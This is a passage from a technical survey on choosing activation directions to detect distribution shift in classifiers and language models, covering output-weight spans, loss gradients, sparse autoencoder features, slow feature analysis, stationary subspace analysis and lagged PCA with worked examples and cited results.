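The activations did better in the smallest windows, while separate tests on the outputs were clearly better in the largest. The kernel tests used at most 1,000 reference images because they require so much computation, and this limit may have hurt their performance in large windows. In Arnal and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, hidden layers mostly did better than outputs, so the advantage of outputs in *Failing Loudly* isn't a general rule.

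Bar-Shalom and colleagues also proposed a detector that uses only the model's confidence. It sets ten confidence thresholds on the reference data and checks whether too few new inputs exceed them. With windows of 50 images, it reached an AUROC above 90% on all three networks they tested. In a simulated run with a million reference images, it took about 0.0005 seconds per window, compared with 95 seconds for separate tests on the output probabilities. Those tests are slow because they reprocess the whole reference set for each window. A monitor that stores only the mean and variance of each score also avoids this reprocessing.

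### Directions that can change the prediction

The last layer of a classifier computes a logit $l_c = w_c^\top x + b_c$ for each class $c$, where $x$ is the vector of activations entering the layer, $w_c$ is the class's weight vector and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so $x$ affects them only through the differences between weight vectors. With $C$ classes, these differences span at most $C-1$ dimensions. If a ten-class classifier has 512 activations before its last layer, at least 503 dimensions are orthogonal to all the differences, and moving $x$ within those dimensions can't change any output probability.

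Suppose there are three activations and two classes, A and B, with weight vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and no constants. The only direction that affects the prediction is the difference between the weight vectors, $(1,-1,0)$, scaled to length one.

| Change | Activations | Logits | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 73% |
| Third activation rises by 3 | (2, 1, 3) | 2 and 1 | 73% |
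| First and second both rise by 3 | (5, 4, 0) | 5 and 4 | 73% |
| First falls by 1, second rises by 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 and 2 | 27% |

A monitor on the output probabilities can't detect either of the first two changes, however many observations it uses. If the third activation normally has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 3, the mean score along $(0,0,1)$ over a window of 50 observations rises by 21 standard errors.

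The operator may want to detect such a shift even though no prediction changes, because the predictions may now be wrong. Suppose the third activation tracks the language of a customer's message, and the classifier was trained only on English. When German messages arrive, the first two activations may stay in their usual range while the answers become little better than guesses. The same activations may also feed another classifier that does use the third one. However, many such shifts are harmless, so the operator may want to give these directions a smaller share of the false alarm rate.

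*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) flags single inputs as outliers using the null space of a layer's weight matrix, which is the set of input directions that don't affect the layer's output. Every matrix that maps to fewer dimensions has such directions, and the paper shows that adding the right noise can visibly alter an image without changing the network's output. This holds for a plain feedforward layer, but in a transformer each block adds its result to its input, so later blocks can still use directions that don't affect one block's result.

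Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *ViM* on a classifier trained on ImageNet. The share of a vector's length that lies in the span of the output weights separated texture photographs from familiar images with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the methods based on logits. The reconstruction error from the major principal components did better still. Both did worse on plant and animal photographs, where the detector has to tell apart very similar classes.

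Their method combines the reconstruction error with the logits. It multiplies the square root of the reconstruction error by a constant, so that its average matches that of the largest logit, and then subtracts $\ln\sum_c e^{l_c}$, which is large when the model is confident. Across four sets of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best existing method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* later reported an average of 89% for the method on a vision transformer, compared with 71% and 75% for two methods that used only logits. On ResNet-50 the gap was only about two percentage points. All these results are for single images, but they suggest that a monitor should cover directions both inside and outside the span of the output weights.

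*WeiPer* (2024) uses directions closer to the output weights. It randomly tilts each class's weight vector by a set angle and projects the activations onto the tilted vectors. Purely random directions worked worse because familiar and unfamiliar images had nearly the same scores along them.

In many models, every direction in the activations entering the output layer affects the logits. A vision transformer with 768 activations and 1,000 classes can use every dimension, and so can a language model with 4,096 activations and a 100,000-token vocabulary. The operator can then use a singular value decomposition of the output weight matrix to rank directions by how much they move the logits. If the language model only chooses among five fixed one-token answers, just four of the 4,096 dimensions affect that choice.

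### Gradients of the loss

Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor how the model would need to change to fit each new example better. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, they compute the gradient of the log-likelihood $\log P(y \mid x)$ with respect to the model's parameters. Statisticians call this gradient the score vector, although it is unrelated to the scores along a direction. For the last layer of a classifier, the part that belongs to class $c$ is

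$$\big(\mathbf{1}[y=c] - p_c\big)\,x,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 if $c$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. It is the prediction error for that class multiplied by the activation vector.

If the predicted probabilities are right, the errors average to zero for every kind of input. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the activations stay at $(2,1,0)$ but a policy change makes A correct 40% of the time instead of 73%. The average gradient for class A becomes $(0.40-0.73)\times(2,1,0) = (-0.66,-0.33,0)$. No activation monitor could detect this concept drift, because the activations have not changed.

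The gradient can also reveal a change that does not affect the error rate. Suppose two kinds of input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equally common, and A is correct 70% of the time for both. A model that always predicts A is wrong 30% of the time. If A becomes correct 80% of the time for $x_1$ and 60% of the time for $x_2$, the error rate is still 30%, but the average gradient changes from zero to $0.05\,(x_1-x_2)$.

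Zhang and colleagues keep a running average of the gradient that gives recent examples more weight, and raise an alarm when its $T^2$ exceeds a limit. They estimate the covariance matrix on the training data and set the limit on separate data, since using the same data for both would make the limit too low. A ten-class last layer with 512 activations already has 5,120 weights, so the covariance matrix may have no usable inverse. They suggest monitoring only some of the parameters or adding a small constant to all the variances.

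The method needs correct labels for new inputs, and Zhang and colleagues intend it for changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ rather than $P(X)$. It can still react to covariate shift, because an imperfect model's gradients average to zero over the whole training set but not over each kind of input. Labels sampled from the model's own predictions can't replace correct ones, because the expected gradient is then zero for any input. For a language model, the prompt supplies labels of a sort, since the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Gradients from these labels would respond to a change in the text, but they wouldn't show whether the model's replies are correct.

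Correct answers are easiest to get when a model predicts measurements that soon arrive. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in the loss gradient to decide when to update neural networks that predict a physical system's behaviour. In simulations, including one of metal printing with gradually changing material properties, the whole framework predicted more accurately after updates than the alternatives tested.

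### Directions with no variance in the reference data

*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) extends the case for minor components to directions along which the reference activations don't vary at all. The paper is entirely theoretical and concerns a model that changes, for example through fine-tuning, while the inputs stay the same.

Let $H$ be the matrix of reference activations with one row per token, and let the columns of $V_0$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length one with $HV_0 = 0$. After the change, the same inputs produce activations $\hat{H} = H + \Delta H$. Pandey measures the leak into the previously silent directions,

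$$\lVert \hat{H}V_0\rVert_F^2 = \lVert \Delta H\,V_0\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared scores of all tokens along all $k$ directions. There was nothing along these directions before, so the monitor doesn't have to separate the change from normal variation.

Pandey proves that the leak lies between $k$ times the smallest and $k$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\Delta H^\top\Delta H$, then incorrectly concludes that a leak of at least $\varepsilon$ means the smallest eigenvalue is at least $\varepsilon/k$. The bounds only imply this for the largest eigenvalue. If there are two silent directions and the change affects only one of them, the leak is positive but the smallest eigenvalue is 0. This error doesn't undermine the basic idea, since any leak still shows that something changed.

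The alarm threshold is a bigger practical problem. Pandey derives it by assuming that new activations vary equally in all directions. With 100 silent directions out of 4,096, the leak, which is the share of total squared length in those directions, would then be about 2.4%. With 5,000 tokens and Pandey's error parameter set to 0.01, the threshold is about 2.5%. But an unchanged model would have a leak of 0%, so the leak could grow to more than 2% without triggering an alarm. A threshold just above the rounding error in held-out data would be far more sensitive.

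For changed inputs, the proof no longer applies as it stands. It compares each token's activations before and after the change, and assumes that the difference is small relative to the activations themselves. New inputs have no matching tokens in the reference data, and their activations can differ a great deal. The operator can still project the new activations onto $V_0$ and measure their size, but what a non-zero result means depends on why the direction was silent:

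| Why the direction has no variance | Held-out reference data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights prevent any movement along it | No movement | No movement |
| There were too few reference vectors | Movement | Movement |
| The reference inputs never use it | No movement | Possible movement |

A neuron that can never switch on belongs in the first row. It may reveal a change in the model, but not in the inputs. The second row is the sampling problem described earlier, in which ordinary new inputs would set off constant alarms. Only the third row supports extending the argument to changed inputs. For example, if a neuron responds only to computer code and the reference data contain none, the first code prompt will stand out.

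An operator can find such directions by keeping only those that stay silent on a large held-out set but move when the model processes a deliberately broad mixture of inputs. Because of rounding, few directions have exactly zero variance, so Pandey treats those with variance below a small cutoff as silent. In practice, many of these are very minor components and just as hard to estimate. Pandey also assumes in one theorem that movement along silent directions doesn't affect the model's output. That may be false for the code neuron, which could have a strong effect the first time it switches on.

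### Labelled concept directions

If the operator can name a change they care about, they can get a direction for it from labelled examples, such as prompts with and without code. The simplest choice is the difference $\delta$ between the mean activations of the two groups. Usually $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is better, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, because it also accounts for normal variation. If both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, no other direction separates their means by more standard deviations.

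In the earlier example, two activations have a correlation of 0.8 and the first rises by 0.5, so $\delta$ points along the first activation. Monitoring that direction detects the shift in 83% of windows of 50. Monitoring $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, detects it in more than 99.9% of windows. With thousands of activations, the operator should shrink the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ before inverting it, or find the direction with a regularised logistic regression.

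A concept direction mainly detects changes in how common or how strong the concept is, and an alarm on it is labeled with that concept. Suppose code and ordinary prompts differ by four standard deviations along a code direction, and the share of code rises from 10% to 20%. A monitor would detect this change about a quarter of the time with a window of 50 prompts, and about 80% of the time with a window of 200.

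The monitor can't detect changes at right angles to all of its concept directions. A direction may also stop tracking its concept when the inputs are unfamiliar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on eight shifted datasets, which included text in other languages and questions about cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the activations generally remained more accurate than classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features. This supports finding concept directions from the activations rather than from autoencoder features, although the study measured classification, not shift detection.

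### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without labels. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \max(0,\,Wx+b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

Training makes the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ small while keeping few features active. Each feature's value depends on a projection of $x$ but, unlike an ordinary score, stays at zero until that projection passes a threshold. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

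There is little evidence for monitoring individual features to detect distribution shift, because the most relevant studies use features in other ways. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) count how many different features an input activates. They trained a small language model and its sparse autoencoders on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to new stories. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. It also rose in Llama 3.1 8B when they added typos to exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, that model's accuracy fell from 67% to 51%.

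They also combined the features and the reconstruction error into one number. It divides the error by $s$, its median on the training data, and weights each feature by how rarely it is active. If a share $p_i$ of the training examples activates feature $i$, the number is

$$\sum_i z_i \ln\Big(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\Big) + \frac{1}{s}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2.$$

A feature that is active in one example in 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, while one that is active half the time gets a weight of 0. The average was 528 for clean stories and 569 for stories with typos in half the words. When only a fifth of the words had typos, the distribution overlapped considerably with that of clean stories, so this number would work better averaged over a window of inputs than as a test of single inputs.

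*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that activations concentrate on fewer dimensions when inputs are less familiar. But it measures the raw dimensions of the last hidden layer, while Suresh and colleagues count features, mostly in earlier layers. An operator who monitors how many features or dimensions are active should therefore set both an upper and a lower limit.

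The best detection results with the features themselves come from images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares each image's features with the average for its predicted class. Across eight sets of unfamiliar images, this method's average AUROC on a vision transformer was 92%, compared with 89% for the best alternative, but it had almost no advantage on ResNet-50. The researchers also had a vision-language model name the features and judge whether the active ones fitted each image. The model judged that they fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, so the names could help to describe a shift. The paper lists the need to train a separate autoencoder for each layer as a limitation.

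Harmless rewording is a likely source of false alarms. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that different versions of the same request can activate different features. Some of these changes recur across versions, which the paper confirms on separate prompts for 27 sparse autoencoders from eight language models. An operator could use the same method to identify the features that respond to wording and leave them out of the monitor.

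The number of features is another difficulty. The sparse autoencoder that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama has 65,536 features. Suppose each is active in one prompt in 1,000, independently of the others. A given feature would be active in three or more prompts of a 50-prompt window only about once in 53,000 windows, but an average of 1.2 features would do so per window. An operator should therefore use recorded shifts to pick a few dozen features in advance, or track totals such as the number of active features. Totals are also more stable, since two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights can learn different features.

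### Data, costs and blind spots

The main blind spots differ enough that two inexpensive methods can cover more than a larger set of directions of one kind:

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projections | Reference data for means and variances | Very low | Sparse shifts and shifts along minor components |
| Autoencoder | Reference data, plus training data if trained | Moderate to high | Changes that its compressed numbers don't preserve |
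| Output probabilities | Reference data | Very low for classifiers | Changes that leave the probabilities the same |
| Domain classifier | Reference data and a large new sample | Training for each new sample | Shifts in small samples |
| Span of the output weights | The weights and reference data | Low | Movement outside the span |
| Directions outside that span | The weights and reference data | Low | Movement inside the span; may not exist in large-vocabulary models |
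| Loss gradients | Correct answers for new inputs | Labelling, plus gradient computation | Covariate shift that leaves the average gradient at zero |
| Zero-variance directions | Many reference vectors and a broad test set | Low once found | Familiar inputs in new proportions |
| Labelled concept directions | Labelled examples of each concept | Low after labelling | Concepts that nobody labelled |
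| Sparse autoencoder features | A large set of activations, or a published autoencoder | High to train, moderate to run | Changes that its features don't represent, unless the operator also tracks the reconstruction error |

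## Slow and fast variation as a basis for choosing directions

Principal component analysis doesn't use the order of the data. Shuffling a year of reference activations leaves the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors unchanged. But the order shows whether the scores along a direction jump around from one input to the next or drift over weeks. This matters for a monitor that averages scores over windows, because variation between individual inputs mostly cancels in a window's mean, while variation that lasts longer than a window doesn't.

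### Two directions with nearly the same variance

Suppose an operator compares two directions, one drifting and one steady, by computing the mean score along each over windows of 400 independent inputs. Within any window, the scores along both directions have a variance of 1. The expected score along the drifting direction varies between windows with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because different customers use the model on different days. Along the steady direction, that standard deviation is 0.05.

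The total variance of the scores is the variance within windows plus the variance between them. The mean of a window has no such contribution from individual inputs except a sampling error with a variance of 1/400. If the mean score along each direction now shifts by 0.3, the results are very different:

| | Drifting direction | Steady direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the scores | 1.25 | 1.0025 |
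| Standard deviation of the window means | 0.503 | 0.071 |
| Shift of 0.3, in those standard deviations | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Chance of an alarm per window, with 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 95% |

The total variances are so close that a rule based on major and minor components would hardly distinguish the two directions. Longer windows don't make the shift easier to detect along the drifting direction if the drift outlasts them. With 40,000 inputs per window, the sampling error almost disappears and the shift is about 6 standard deviations along the steady direction but still only 0.6 along the drifting one.

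These alarm rates apply when the operator knows how much the window means normally vary. An operator who instead treated all inputs as independent and computed the threshold from the total variance would get false alarms on 77% of normal windows for the drifting direction and 7% for the steady one.

### Stable or drifting normal conditions

An operator can make two opposite assumptions about how inputs vary over time. One is that under normal conditions individual inputs vary quickly but come from the same stable distribution, while a shift builds up slowly and then lasts. This might be true of an image classifier that reads forms from a single scanner whose lamp gradually dims. Fast variation is then noise and slow variation is the signal, so the operator should average over long windows. If a score has a variance of 1, a shift of 0.05 in its mean is one standard error in a window of 400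 inputs, but five in a window of 10,000.

The other assumption is that normal conditions drift and the shift is abrupt. For example, a support chatbot may get more questions about refunds in January and more from students in September, and then start receiving legal documents on the day a law firm signs up. Slow variation is then a nuisance, so the operator can leave out the directions that drift, or compare each window with recent ones and look for a jump.

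If conditions drift but the operator assumes they are stable, the slow directions cause repeated false alarms. If the operator raises the threshold until these stop, the monitor will miss moderate shifts along the same directions. If conditions are stable but the operator treats slow changes as normal, the monitor can miss a gradual shift however large it becomes. For example, suppose a mean rises by 0.01 per window for 30 windows, and sampling error alone gives the difference between consecutive window means a standard deviation of 0.07. Each step is only 0.14 standard deviations, but by the end the mean is six standard errors from its original value.

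Sometimes normal drift and the shift are both slow and lie along the same direction, so neither assumption works. Choosing other directions can't separate them, so the operator needs other information, such as the calendar or a sample of labelled inputs.

### Finding out which assumption holds

To measure drift, an operator can divide the reference data into windows in time order. For each candidate direction, they divide the variance of the window means by the variance expected from sampling error, which is the variance within windows divided by the window size. If the inputs are independent and conditions are stable, this ratio is about 1. In the example, it is 101 for the drifting direction and 2 for the steady one. With 100 windows, chance moves the ratio by only about 0.14, so even a ratio of 2 indicates some drift. Recomputing the ratio after shuffling the inputs gives a baseline that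 doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed.

A high ratio may also come from short bursts of similar inputs, such as twenty prompts in a row from one user. Lengthening the windows distinguishes bursts from slow drift. If bursts are the cause, then once windows are much longer than the bursts, quadrupling their length cuts the variance of the window means to about a quarter. With slow drift that lasts longer than the new windows, the variance barely falls. Along the drifting direction, going from 400 to 1,600 inputs per window would reduce it only from 0.2525 to 0.2506.

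Reference data can't show cycles longer than the period they cover, so a direction that is steady throughout March may still drift every December. The data also can't show how a future shift will arrive, because they contain only conditions the operator accepted as normal. Past incidents and knowledge of likely causes are better evidence for that. For example, a shift caused by a software release or a new customer starts on a specific date, while one caused by a gradual change in who uses the model doesn't.

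Within the same layer, some directions can be steady while others drift. An operator can monitor the steady directions for both slow and abrupt shifts, and use the drifting ones only to detect large jumps. Dropping the drifting directions entirely is riskier, because a new topic may move the activations along the same directions as ordinary changes in topic.

### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced a way to find slowly varying features without labels. They applied it to models of the visual system, where the signal from the eye changes quickly while the object in view stays the same. The method looks for a function of the input, $y(t) = g(x(t))$, that changes as little as possible over time:

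$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot{y}^2 \rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle y \rangle = 0,\ \ \langle y^2 \rangle = 1,$$

where $\dot{y}$ is the rate of change and the angle brackets denote an average over time. Without the requirement of unit variance, the best solution would be a constant. Each further feature must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. As the web page *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* points out, the feature at any moment depends only on the input at that moment. The method therefore doesn't get slow features simply by smoothing the signal, which would delay an alarm.

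The original method allows nonlinear functions, such as products of two inputs. A monitor that projects activations onto directions needs only the linear version, which *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) describes for industrial processes:

1. Subtract the mean and compute the covariance matrix $\Psi = A\Pi A^\top$, with the eigenvectors in $A$ and the eigenvalues in $\Pi$.
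2. Whiten the data with $z_t = \Pi^{-1/2}A^\top x_t$, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Compute the differences $z_t - z_{t-1}$ and their covariance matrix.
4. Find the eigenvectors $p$ of this second matrix. Those with the smallest eigenvalues give the slow features, and the rest give the fast ones.

In the original activation space, each feature is the score along $A\Pi^{-1/2}p$, which the operator can rescale to length one.

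If a score has a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ between consecutive observations, the differences have a variance of $2(1-\rho)$. The slowest features are therefore those with the highest $\rho$. In the example, $\rho$ is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ for the drifting direction and 0.0025 for the steady one. The variances of the differences are therefore 1.6 and 1.995, so the method separates two directions that PCA treats as almost equal.

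"Slow" in this sense includes abrupt changes, as long as they are rare, because a signal that rarely jumps can have the same average squared change as one that drifts. In *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott (2003) generated series of 6,000 points from two simple chaotic equations while varying a hidden parameter. Nonlinear slow feature analysis recovered the parameter with a correlation of 0.96 or higher, whether it varied smoothly or jumped between fixed values.

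Slow feature analysis therefore can't distinguish normal drift from a lasting shift. If a recording contains no drift, but the mean along a direction rises by 1 halfway through, the correlation between consecutive scores is 0.2, the same as for the drifting direction in the example, which had no shift. If a recording contains neither drift nor a shift, the method still returns a slowest direction, but chance determines which one.

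The operator should thus decide how to use the slow features based on the recording. If they assume stable conditions, they need a recording that includes a real or staged shift, and they monitor the slow features from it. If they assume drifting conditions, they run the method on normal data alone and leave out the slowest features or give them wide thresholds.

Engineers who monitor chemical plants often keep both the slow and the fast features. They also monitor how much the slow features change from one time step to the next, since a plant can settle at a new temperature while still responding to disturbances as before. In *Control Performance Monitoring with Temporal Features and Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhao and Huang describe combining slow feature analysis with cointegration analysis for plants whose normal conditions change over time. Cointegration analysis looks for combinations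 of drifting variables whose drifts cancel. If one activation rises by 1 and another by 2 whenever the share of students among users grows, twice the first activation minus the second stays level. This kind of combination is a natural candidate for monitoring when normal conditions drift.

Noise is less of a problem than the method's use of the smallest eigenvalues might suggest. Whitening enlarges small, fast noise before the method takes differences, so the noise ends up among the fast features. In Wiskott's tests on one equation, adding 10% noise lowered the correlation with the true parameter only from 0.96 to 0.94, and 50% noise lowered it to 0.71. On another equation, 10% noise lowered it from 0.997 to 0.70. On a third system, the Lorenz equations, the results were very unreliable even though the data were simulated.

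The number of dimensions is a more serious obstacle for activations. Using all products of pairs would turn 4,096 activations into about 8.4 million functions. Even the linear version can find slow directions that don't exist. For $n$ independent, normally distributed observations in $D$ dimensions, the highest correlation between consecutive scores that the method finds by chance is about $\sqrt{c(2-c)}$, where $c = D/n$:

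| Dimensions | Inputs | Highest correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.28 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

With 4,096 activations and 100,000 inputs, the correlation expected by chance exceeds the real correlation of 0.2 along the drifting direction. The operator should therefore reduce the activations to a few dozen candidate directions, then check on later data that the slow ones remain slow.

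The time step also affects which directions look slow. Differences between consecutive prompts are small along any direction whose score stays the same throughout one user's session, whether or not that score drifts over weeks. To find drift over days, the operator should average the scores over each hour or day and apply the method to those averages.

### Stationary subspace analysis

Linear slow feature analysis misses changes in spread. If the variance of a score alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 every few hours while its mean stays at 0, consecutive scores remain uncorrelated. Stationary subspace analysis can detect this change because it compares means and covariances between long blocks of consecutive observations, called epochs.

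Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis*, start from a model in which the observed data are a fixed mixture of hidden sources:

$$x(t) = A_s\,s_s(t) + A_n\,s_n(t).$$

The sources in $s_s$ are stationary, meaning their means and covariances are the same in every epoch, while those in $s_n$ are not. The sources needn't be independent. A strong stationary source can hide a weak non-stationary one in every observed variable, so picking out individual variables that seem to change may miss it.

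To separate the sources, the analyst divides the data into $K$ epochs and whitens them so that the average epoch has a mean of 0 and the identity matrix as its covariance. For a set of perpendicular directions, let $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\Sigma_i$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the scores in epoch $i$. The directions that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(-\log\det\hat\Sigma_i + \lVert\hat\mu_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

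are the most stationary ones. Apart from a constant factor and a constant, the sum is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence of the epochs from the average epoch.

If each window in the earlier example is an epoch, the drifting direction is expected to contribute 0.255 per epoch and the steady one 0.0075. A perfectly stationary direction would contribute 0.005 because of sampling error. The direction whose variance alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 would contribute about 0.15, even though its mean is constant.

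Earlier versions of the method found only the stationary directions and treated the directions perpendicular to them as non-stationary. Blythe and colleagues show that this approach is best for detecting changes in the mean, but not if the covariance between stationary and non-stationary sources changes. They therefore find the most non-stationary directions by maximising the same sum. When the epochs are of equal length, this also maximises the evidence against stationarity in a likelihood-ratio test.

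They use the resulting directions as input to algorithms that find change points in a recording. In simulations, data with two non-stationary sources, whose variances changed between epochs, became harder to segment as they added stationary sources. With 12 or more stationary sources, a clustering algorithm applied to all the data did little better than chance. When applied to the two most non-stationary directions, it still found useful information with 30 stationary sources. The method also improved the results of two other algorithms, except where the changes in variance were very small.

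They then tested it on vibration measurements from two pumps, one with worn gears and one almost free of faults. They spliced the recordings together at random to get 10,000 time points in seven channels, so the true change points were known. Detection improved when they discarded at least three of the seven directions, but their stationarity test supported discarding only two. The test is useful for checking whether a direction carries any information about change, but a direction that carries some can still add enough noise to make detection worse.

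All these recordings already contained the changes to be found. An operator choosing directions in advance can imitate this by alternating normal and deliberately shifted inputs, then keeping the most non-stationary directions. Those directions suit the shifts in the recording but may miss others. If the recording covers only normal conditions, the operator can apply the drifting assumption by minimising the same objective and monitoring the stationary directions. A recording that mixes normal drift with real shifts is no guide to which directions to monitor, because the sum depends only on the size of a change, not its cause.

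The method fails on a whole layer if epochs are short. With 4,096 activations and epochs of 400 inputs, thousands of directions have zero variance within any one epoch. Maximising the sum would then select these directions, since $-\log\det\hat\Sigma_i$ becomes infinite. As with slow feature analysis, the operator has to reduce the number of dimensions first. Blythe and colleagues chose the number of stationary directions for the pump data by fitting the method on the first half and comparing its objective on the second half with the value after shuffling the time points. The same check would help detect overfitting on activations.

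### Principal components of lagged observations

Slow feature analysis and stationary subspace analysis look for directions at a single point in time. Lagged PCA, which engineers call dynamic PCA, includes the recent past in each observation. With a lag of $l$, it replaces $x_t$ with the longer vector

$$\tilde{x}_t = (x_{t-l}, \dots, x_{t-1}, x_t),$$

which has $D(l+1)$ entries, and applies ordinary PCA to these vectors. The covariance matrix now also contains covariances between different times.

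This lets the components capture relations that involve a delay. Suppose that activation B at each step has a correlation of 0.9 with activation A one step earlier, and that there are no other correlations. Ordinary PCA does not detect this relation, but lagged PCA gives a minor component proportional to $B_t - A_{t-1}$, with a variance of 0.1. If the mean of B rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the score along this component moves by 1.12 of its own standard deviations.

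But a minor lagged component can be useless for detecting a lasting shift. If a single activation has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value, the minor component is proportional to $x_t - x_{t-1}$. A lasting rise in the mean raises both values equally after the first step, so the score changes only at that step. The major component, proportional to $x_t + x_{t-1}$, stays shifted, but it also varies slowly under normal conditions. An operator should therefore check how far each lagged component moves when all the lagged copies shift by the same amount.

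### The Tennessee Eastman test

Tveten and Glad's tailored PCA chooses components by simulating changes. They tested a lagged version on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant that produces 52 variables every three minutes (41 measurements and 11 control inputs). The training data had only 500 observations. Each of the 20 faults had 500 test runs of 960 observations, with the fault starting after observation 160. Most faults changed only a few variables.

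Lags of two and three left too much autocorrelation, so Tveten and Glad used a lag of five, which gives vectors with 312 entries. They applied each simulated change to all six copies of a variable. They compared about 20 tailored components with the 20 smallest and the 20 largest. They set the thresholds for these methods with a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive observations, aiming for a false alarm probability of 1% over the 155 usable observations before the fault.

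They also included the standard industrial method, which keeps the major lagged components that explain 95% of the variance. It monitors these with $T^2$ and the remainder with $Q$, using textbook formulas for the thresholds. The table below gives the average delay, in observations, for a selection of faults. The tailored components in this table come from an equal mixture of simulated changes in means, variances and correlations.

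| | 20 minor components | Tailored components | 20 major components | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm probability | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 18.2% |
| Fault 1 (mean) | 14.6 | 7.4 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Fault 4 (mean) | 757.8 | 20.3 | 127.9 | 1.0 |
| Fault 10 (variance) | 45.0 | 28.6 | 317.0 | 158.0 |
| Fault 11 (variance) | 308.0 | 24.0 | 635.9 | 9.2 |
| Fault 19 (other) | 723.2 | 14.6 | 692.1 | 19.1 |
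| Fault 9 (variance) | 800.0 | 766.4 | 663.4 | 401.6 |

A delay of 800 observations, or 40 hours, means the monitor missed the fault in every run. None of the methods reliably detected faults 3 or 9.

The major components failed because their scores drift under normal conditions. Even with thresholds designed for autocorrelated data, they raised false alarms in almost 16% of runs and detected most faults more slowly than the tailored components. This illustrates the drifting assumption, since the components with the most variance also had the longest-lasting normal variation.

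Tailored components detected all 20 faults sooner than minor components did. This surprised Tveten and Glad, because the two kinds of components had performed almost equally in their earlier simulations. One possible reason is that some minor lagged components are close to pure differences over time, so they barely respond to a lasting change in the mean. Tailoring would leave these out. That could explain the result for fault 4, but not for fault 11, which is a change in variance. Tailoring to only changes in means or only changes in variances made detection slightly faster, but the better setting was not clearly related to the type of fault.

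The standard method's detection delays were short partly because it raised so many false alarms. Even so, the fastest version of tailored PCA was at least as fast on 13 of the 20 faults. When Tveten and Glad used a very large extra dataset to correct the standard method's thresholds, tailored PCA was faster on 15.

These results may not carry over to activations. In a chemical plant, the same materials flow through connected equipment, so past values strongly predict later ones. Consecutive prompts from unrelated users have no such connection, so lags would mostly add noise. Lags make more sense for video frames or for turns in one conversation. They also make the vectors much larger. With five lags, 4,096 activations become 24,576 entries, with about 302 million distinct variances and covariances. An operator could instead apply lagged PCA to the scores along 50 previously chosen directions,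 which gives only 300 entries.

### Timescales in language model activations

Research on the timescales of language model activations has mostly studied variation across tokens within a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. It also found that activations occupy more dimensions at later positions. This is another reason, besides massive activations, why a monitor that pools all tokens could flag longer prompts as a distribution shift.

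Several researchers have built the distinction between slow and fast variation into sparse autoencoders. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that an activation vector combines high-level information that stays about the same throughout a text with local information that changes from token to token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets each feature learn its own timescale and accumulates its activity over the text. Training used no subject labels, but in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B the accumulated values of the slowest features separated exam questions by subject more clearly than the model's activations or an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. The separation weakened gradually as faster features were added. The evidence for Gemma-2-2B is a two-dimensional map of the features, which shows clusters but doesn't measure how well a monitor would detect a change in subject.

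A direction whose activation changes slowly within a text may either stay steady or drift over months of use. If every prompt has a single subject, a direction that represents the subject barely changes from token to token, but its daily average depends on which subjects people ask about. Such a direction suits an operator who expects the mix of subjects to stay the same, but it is one of the directions most likely to cause false alarms if users change subjects with the seasons.

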